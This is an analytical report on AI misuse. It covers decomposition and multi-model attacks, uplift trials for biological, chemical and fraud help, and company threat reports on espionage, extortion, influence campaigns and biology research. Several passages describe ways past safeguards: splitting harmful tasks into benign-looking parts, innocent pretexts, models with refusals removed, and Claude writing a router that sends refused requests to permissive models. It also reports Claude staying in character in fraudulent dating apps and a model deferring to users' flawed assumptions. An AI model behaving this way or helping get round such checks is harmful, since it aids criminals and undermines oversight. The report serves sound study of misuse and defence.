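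The results in chemistry were less clear, and with that small model the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the right answer from a list is far easier than making a weapon. But the experiment shows that a filter can work as intended on most individual answers and still let the forbidden knowledge through.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues also proved that any defence that limits this leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. One defence they analysed withholds answers at random, which reduces the model's usefulness in proportion to the share withheld. More generally, a model with such a defence can remain useful only if honest users want to learn something different from what the attacker wants to learn. A server's owner and an intruder both want to know its weaknesses, so no defence of this kind can let the model tell the owner about them while keeping them from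 the intruder.

### One conversation, many accounts, several models

Harm that builds up within one conversation is the easiest kind to notice, because a safeguard can take the earlier messages into account. Some of the individual steps may also be harmful in themselves. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an AI agent working through a task split into parts typically does some smaller harm, such as accessing someone's credentials, several steps before it completes the main harm.

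A harmful task is much harder to recognise when its parts are seen separately. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks for agents that use tools such as databases and messaging systems, covering crimes from data theft to invoice fraud. An AI model divided each task into about six parts on average. The leading agents usually refused the whole tasks, but they refused the parts far less often and often completed the crime. Three separate safety models, shown one part at a time, rated about 97% of the parts benign.

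A developer might still notice such a task. If a safety model has an independent 3% chance of flagging each part, it will flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks. The developer would then have to tell those flags apart from false alarms about honest work. Kothamasu and colleagues also designed their tasks to be divisible, so their results do not show how many real crimes an attacker could split up this way.

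If one person sends all the pieces from one account, the developer may be able to put them together. Researchers have begun to test defences that do this, as in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). But the attacker may use several accounts, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if the developer cannot connect those accounts.

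Suppose three accounts each request a different piece of information, and the three pieces could be harmful when combined. The accounts might belong to one attacker, who will combine the answers, or to three strangers, who will not. If everything the developer can see is the same in both cases, any defence will treat them the same way. The dual-use argument therefore applies to groups of requests as well as to single ones. A better classifier would not help, because the requests do not show who will receive the answers.

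Sun and colleagues proved that a defence can still work if attackers get only one try and use new accounts while honest users have recognisable, long-standing ones, because the developer can be stricter with new accounts. This advantage disappears once attackers can try again and learn from which requests get through. With any low limit on blocked honest requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of tries grows.

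They then tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help that the attacks needed. The defences could block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

These figures apply to a deliberately difficult case. The researchers included only tasks that an attacker could split into individually permissible requests, and they assumed that he could keep obtaining accounts that nobody could link. Reliably identifying users, imposing a cost for each new account, or controlling how people use the answers would make the attack harder.

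An attacker can also divide the work among models from different companies, so that no single developer receives all the requests. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observed that many malicious tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but malicious one. A strong model with good safeguards will do the difficult part, and a weaker model that rarely refuses can do the rest.

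In one experiment, researchers tried to produce working software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded alone because it refused. The open-weight model Llama 2 70B succeeded at most about 3% of the time, mainly because it lacked the skill. Together the two models succeeded 43% of the time, the largest gain in the experiment. The gain was smaller for Mistral 7B, another open model, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, and the researchers acknowledge that human experts would have been better judges.

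Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to misuse without producing anything malicious. A developer that tests only its own model would miss this contribution, and the risk can grow after release whenever another company publishes a better open model. More recently, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that training an open model on harmless-looking answers from a well-protected model can also make the open model more capable of harm.

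### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their AI Snake Oil essay that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the harm in the linked page or attachment. The model that writes the email never receives that page or attachment, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

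They make the same point about disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context himself. So they want most defences outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They do not call refusals or red teaming useless, and they acknowledge that defences elsewhere place a large burden on the rest of society.

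In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe accepts many of these points but objects to the general rule. He argues that developers have to decide case by case whether to intervene in the model or in the system or setting around it.

The strongest argument for building refusals into the model is that they make misuse harder even when they can't prevent it. A criminal who asks an agent to carry out a whole phishing operation, including the email, the fake website and the collection of passwords, also gives it the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. Kothamasu and colleagues found that agents usually refuse such complete tasks. To get help, the criminal has to divide the work, conceal its purpose and put the results together. AI can do some of this, as it did in that experiment, so getting around refusals may become easier over time.

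He could also switch to an open model. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) calls safeguards "modestly effective" for models that developers run on their own machines. Well-funded attackers who turn to open models have to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. Rescorla does not think this will stop sophisticated attackers. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he wants policy to focus on the harm that follows from misuse.

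Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the extra effort matters for a particular harm. Email filters already catch many phishing messages regardless of who wrote them, so a model's refusal to write one adds little protection. A refusal is more valuable where other defences are weak and the attacker has no good substitute for the model. An intruder who can't get a routine scan from Fable can run free software instead. But if only the strongest models can find a certain flaw in the server, he may have to wait until an open model can find it too. The owner can use that time to repair the flaw if someone on her side has access to one of the stronger models.

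## How much does a model's help add to what a person could do without it?

How much a refusal protects people depends on what the refused help would have added, and researchers measure this with uplift trials. They recruit people with a certain level of skill and divide them, ideally at random, into two groups that attempt the same task. One group can use the model as well as the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Experts then grade the work, preferably without knowing which group produced it. A common way to express the result is a ratio:

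$$\text{uplift}=\frac{\text{average score with the model}}{\text{average score without it}}$$

An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio is hard to interpret without the control group's score. If the control group averages 25%, uplift cannot exceed 4, even if everyone with the model gets full marks. If it averages 1%, a gain of one percentage point gives an uplift of 2.

Developers usually run these trials on a version of the model without its safeguards, so the results show how much help the safeguards need to block, not the residual risk with them in place. Researchers also try to keep the control group from using AI, which is harder now that search engines show AI summaries. This comparison measures what the model adds to an internet without AI, rather than its marginal risk compared with rival models.

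### Why test scores cannot replace a trial

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is much cheaper to run than a trial. Models now do very well on some benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, human experts average 22%, while Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 58%.

A model's benchmark score does not show that a novice could get the same answers from the model, notice the wrong ones and act on the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using AI often did worse than the AI did alone. On one molecular biology test,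 novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. Benchmarks can also understate the help a model gives, because a user can question several models for hours and compare their answers.

The same problem arises in cybersecurity. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found that three leading models of 2024 complied with about 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but they judged the models only partially useful to an attacker.

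### Anthropic's weapons trials

In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, and the control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports an average score of 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 25% for the control group, a 2.53-fold uplift. The company had set 2.8 as the threshold for its stronger protections.

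The trial did not clearly show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. If the ±13 points are a margin of error, the uplift could have been anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0, even assuming the controls' 25% was exact.

Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and one such failure can ruin a plan that is otherwise mostly right, so a score of 63% does not mean that a plan had a 63% chance of working. Anthropic still applied stronger protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It gave weaker protections to Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70 in the same kind of trial.

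Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. By February 2026 it was automatically applying the stronger protections to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and it reserved these expensive trials for weaker models whose classification was in doubt.

Anthropic now treats several models, including Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities. A model with these capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic calls this classification conservative because it finds it hard to be confident that any model has reached that level.

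For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with more highly trained people. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a known but difficult virus. The graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would guarantee that the procedure failed. Anthropic reported these averages:

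| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best attempt had two critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

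The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic had spread the 16 hours over three days for the Opus 4.6 group and four days for the Opus 4.5 group, which may have made a difference. With only ten people in each group, chance could also explain the gap. Even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts too.

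### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 gave novices mid-2025 AI models and reached very different results. Zhang and colleagues had 57 people work at computers on eight sets of questions and programming tasks relevant to biological security. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

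Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a large uplift of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is an accuracy of about 18%.

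The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a virology design task, where the controls scored 58% and the AI group scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage of having AI. If so, much of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from AI helping novices find the right information.

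With AI, novices outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, compared with 22% for experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is biased in the novices' favor.

Of those who used AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, which seems too strong. Many of the tasks were test questions that a model might reasonably answer, and people may have met refusals without mentioning them.

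Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

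The researchers gave 77 participants internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

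Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of controls, a difference just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

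### Why the results differ

The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds and 1.4 is a ratio of success rates. As ratios of success rates, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.4. But the two studies also measured different things. A novice at a computer succeeds by submitting the right answer, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out each step and carry it out correctly before moving on to the next.

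AI also helped the novices least with assembling the DNA, where they needed the most help. More than half of the controls could grow cells without AI, but far fewer people managed to assemble the DNA, and the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for it. The AI group requested materials sooner than the controls but was no more likely to request the right ones. Because most people failed at a later step, better results at growing cells could not raise the overall completion rate much.

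Another explanation is that novices did not get all the help the models could give. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Yet people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suspect that using the models well takes more skill than participants learned in a four-hour training session.

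Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Neither study gives a reliable figure for today's models, which are considerably stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users will all improve. On the other hand, their participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, both of which a real attacker would have serious difficulty obtaining.

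### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and cannot easily get from written instructions. For example, a biologist may see that a dish of cells is unhealthy without being able to explain how she knows. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters for biological weapons. Anthropic cites this disagreement as one reason it cannot translate its test results into an estimate of how much Claude would help a real attacker.

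If tacit knowledge is essential, a novice with a perfect protocol will still fail. In the laboratory trial, the completion rate was low, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. Both results are consistent with tacit knowledge being essential. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as keeping cells free of contamination better from demonstrations than from text.

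Zhang and colleagues argue that AI may be substantially lowering the barrier, including the need for tacit knowledge. Novices in their study answered questions about experiments going wrong, a problem people normally learn to handle through experience. But nobody in the study did any laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues call the transfer to a laboratory an urgent open question.

Some of the laboratory results are also evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the controls managed it without a teacher. Many more people failed to assemble DNA, at least partly because it required knowing the right sequences and materials. That knowledge can be written down, so a more accurate model could supply it.

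Even if tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, it may have little effect on uplift. A novice who learns a technique from an online video gets no uplift from the model, because the control group can watch the same video. A chatbot would add more if it could watch someone work and correct their mistakes, or direct machines that do the work. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to such tools, which they did not test.

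### Help to novices and help to experts

Help to novices is dangerous mainly because it increases the number of people who could make a known weapon, while help to experts might allow a capable team to develop a new and worse one. A model can be good at one kind of help and poor at the other, so Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons. As of September 2026, a model crosses that threshold if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

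In April, the threshold was instead whether a model could "significantly help" such a team. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was taken literally, because they made researchers more productive. It said it had meant something more like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the policy.

The change matters for Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic judged that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. Under the new wording, Mythos 5 still fell short of CB-2, a judgement Anthropic called much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic restricted the public version's help with advanced biology.

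Testers have given conflicting accounts of who gains most. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview found it most helpful where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise benefited more. Both could be true if the biggest gains go to trained scientists working just outside their speciality, who lack some of the facts but know enough to challenge a bad answer.

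An exercise with a beneficial task gives this idea some support. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, with experts in using AI and asked each pair to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. After 16 hours with Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams had produced better plans than any specialist team. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

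When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five new teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Every team in both exercises had the model, so the results show how it narrowed the gap between specialists and other biologists, but not how much it added to what either group could do without it. The working-day figure is only the graders' estimate.

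### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2. The conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts, who rated the model's uplift from 0 (no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Three ratings with this much disagreement are weak evidence about the model's ability in chemistry.

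Formal tests can't settle this question as easily as they once did, because many are now saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to show where their abilities end. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most concrete tests, which left the company with less certain evidence.

In one test of expert-level skill, a model has to predict how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function and then design better ones. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the leading edge of the field and found that it matched the top performers. One of its eight attempts beat the best human score for prediction. A model that does this well could still be unable to replace a leading specialist, but this test can no longer provide evidence of that.

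Anthropic also acknowledged in April that its judgements of what models can do increasingly relied on subjective opinion instead of easily interpreted results. It gives experts so much weight because automated tests are short and focus on particular skills, while developing a weapon would be a long project with many points of failure. It considers the tests necessary but not sufficient.

The experts found serious weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. It rarely produced new ideas, tended to accept a user's flawed assumptions, and gave optimistic plans that it revised only when challenged. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. This is a fairly good argument that the model cannot replace a leading specialist, since a team without one might not notice the mistakes.

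The experts had tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its refusal training. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, which it says modestly reduces its confidence in the result. Outside experts took part in the exercises and graded some of the work, but Anthropic reports no independent review of its overall conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. An outside organisation, METR, did test the model's ability to automate AI research.

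Anthropic has responded to the uncertainty mainly with precaution. It gave Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, even though it had decided that the model was below CB-2. Because the safeguards don't depend on that decision, an error in it would matter less, provided that the safeguards work.

### Fraud and cybercrime

Fraud doesn't require a laboratory, and the text a model writes can itself deceive the victim. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested how much help 14 models would give with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026). The study had no human participants or control group, so it was not an uplift trial. Its comparison with web search relied on experts' judgement of what a search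 would find.

The researchers worked with law enforcement and policy experts to write sequences of 12 prompts, covering each crime from planning to avoiding detection. Some sequences stated the criminal purpose openly, while others asked for the same information under an innocent pretext. Another AI model graded the 20,088 responses on two scales from 1 to 6. One scale measured whether a response contained material a criminal could use, and the other whether it went beyond what a web search would provide.

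On the first scale, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. On the second, 67.5% were refusals or no better than basic search results. Only 5.6% of responses contained material that was ready to use or better. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provided relatively little uplift unless the user made a serious effort to get around their safeguards.

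These averages understate what a competent criminal could get, because they include the openly malicious prompts, which a criminal would soon stop using. Innocent pretexts raised the average score by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 points for information, though most models still gave limited help. The researchers used only basic jailbreaks, which made almost no difference, and acknowledge that better ones would probably work.

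Two of the models were open-weight versions altered to remove their refusals. They gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, about four times the overall rate. One of them, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had the highest predicted score for usable material of all the models when requests used innocent pretexts. For this kind of fraud, how rarely a model refuses seems to matter more than its general ability, so a criminal who can run an altered Llama may gain little by getting past the refusals of a much stronger model.

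The study covered only written information. It did not measure how much money or time AI saves a criminal who already knows what to do, or how many more victims it lets him approach. It also left out fake images and video, which are common in reported AI fraud.

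## What misuse has been found in practice?

Trials measure how much a model could help an attacker, but not who tries to misuse one. Most public evidence on that comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe people they have caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns, fraud, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, biological research that could aid weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly training one model on another's answers without permission).

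Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

### Espionage and extortion

Anthropic believes that a group it calls GTG-20006 spies for Russia. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

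The group used AI at every stage. Claude helped it research targets and set up deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' computers, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also maintained the group's malicious software. When a security product detected one of the programs, the agents altered it until it escaped detection. Attackers used to have to rebuild detected tools by hand, which gave defenders time, and automation takes away much of that time. People still chose each target and adjusted the instructions for the automated work.

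ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found that several suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014, had used Claude. They usually began with stolen login details and gave the model a broad goal, such as retrieving data from a victim's systems. The model then explored those systems, which the criminals often did not understand themselves, and wrote and ran programs until it had finished.

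One intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. As in the other cyber cases, people still chose the victims, reviewed the results and made money from them.

The affiliates also stole AI access keys from their victims and used them for further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. A stolen key lets an attacker use AI at the owner's expense and makes the activity look like the owner's. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on such keys. The activist gained access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, many of them connected to European politics, and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement.

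Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, although some attackers used Claude to find previously unknown software flaws. Claude mainly saved labour, so much of the benefit was volume uplift, meaning more attacks for the same effort. Affiliates who could not have navigated a victim's systems unaided also became more likely to succeed.

Google has reached similar conclusions from partly different evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on its Gemini models, its own research and the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for victims, so Google can find attacks that used other companies' models. In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time found an attacker using a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed was developed with the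 help of AI. The attacker planned a mass attack, which Google may have prevented. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a later Google finding that attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly using groups of autonomous AI agents. Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" (Mancini, 2026, in *Google*). But at the level of autonomy Google describes, attacks still involve at least one human operator. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said the attackers used no groundbreaking methods but exploited unfixed problems much faster and at much greater scale.

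### What 832 banned accounts were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a larger sample and gives a less dramatic picture. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. The ShinyHunters affiliates, whose agents did most of the work inside victims' systems, were therefore unusual compared with this earlier sample.

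Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these factors because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

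The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their selection of accounts could also have contributed, since they included only those with enough detail to analyse. The attackers' activities changed much less than the scores did. For example, searching for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

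Guru and colleagues also say that more attackers are using AI. That may be true, but the share of risky accounts in a selected sample is not evidence for it. If a company banned 100 accounts in one period and 50 in the next, the risky share could rise from 33% to 56% even though the number of risky accounts fell from 33 to 28.

Skill made little difference to how many techniques people used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this to AI now doing technical work for people who could not do it themselves. This is plausible, but everyone in the sample used AI, so there is no comparison group to show how wide the gap would have been without it.

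### Influence campaigns

In influence operations, how much AI a group used had little to do with how many people it reached. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that hid behind apparently independent sources.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and they wrote much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

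The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that those reports provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. People reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate their success, so the official denials are better evidence of impact than the operators' claims.

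OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5 of the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. This was the highest rating of any operation OpenAI had disrupted. Anthropic put a French advertising agency's network in Category 2. The agency had used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but hardly anyone engaged with them. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category 4 because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

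The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

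### Fraud and weapons procurement

In some of Anthropic's cases, requests that each looked acceptable caused real harm. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone they met there was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters powered by Claude talking to at least 25,000 people. Users had to pay to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls to make the apps seem genuine.

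The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, so a better view of the whole operation would have helped. But Claude also sometimes recognised in its reasoning that a conversation was harmful, including when users disclosed serious illness, and stayed in character instead of refusing.

In a weapons case, someone used Claude to help obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. The work was mostly price requests, tender documents and searches for suppliers. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

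### Five biology cases

Intent was hardest to judge in biology. The users in all five biology cases were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes. They, or the services they used, hid their identity or location to get around Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and said it was not accusing the scientists of intending harm.

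| Research | Claude's help | Effect of the biological safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Edited research documents and wrote code for the platform that served the scientists | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
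| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of making new medicines | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and a system for improving them | Mostly did not interfere |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the design work and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not interfere |

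The same knowledge could serve either purpose. A scientist who knows which genes help a poxvirus evade the immune system could remove them to weaken the virus, or preserve them to keep it dangerous. The classifier did not act on the poxvirus application, partly because the project's stated aim was to weaken the virus. In the two toxin cases, the classifier worked as designed. Anthropic had built it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new molecules.

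Anthropic had other grounds for suspicion. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, and one of the toxin researchers told Claude to obscure what the substances were. But hiding one's identity is weak evidence of a weapons programme if Anthropic bans everyone in the user's country, because honest scientists there would also have to hide their identities to use Claude. A scientist may not even know the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

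Anthropic banned the accounts it found. In the two toxin cases, the accounts had broken its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to decide whether the research was a weapons project. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised users' locations, and it alerted government authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days and then developed a way to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote most of the code for this after the operator described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

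Headlines saying that Anthropic "blocked" this misuse, such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), are only partly right, because Claude gave some help in all five cases. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical because the researcher had used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. But Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, produced the poxvirus application.

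Two outside experts who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication took the cases seriously but differed in how much they inferred from them. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber wants to restrict models that can help with such work to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the cases as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking AI's help with dangerous pathogens.

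Weber's description goes further than the public evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel advises people not to dismiss the findings or overreact to them. He considers the risks manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards.

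Anthropic's wider search gives some reason for caution about the five cases. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

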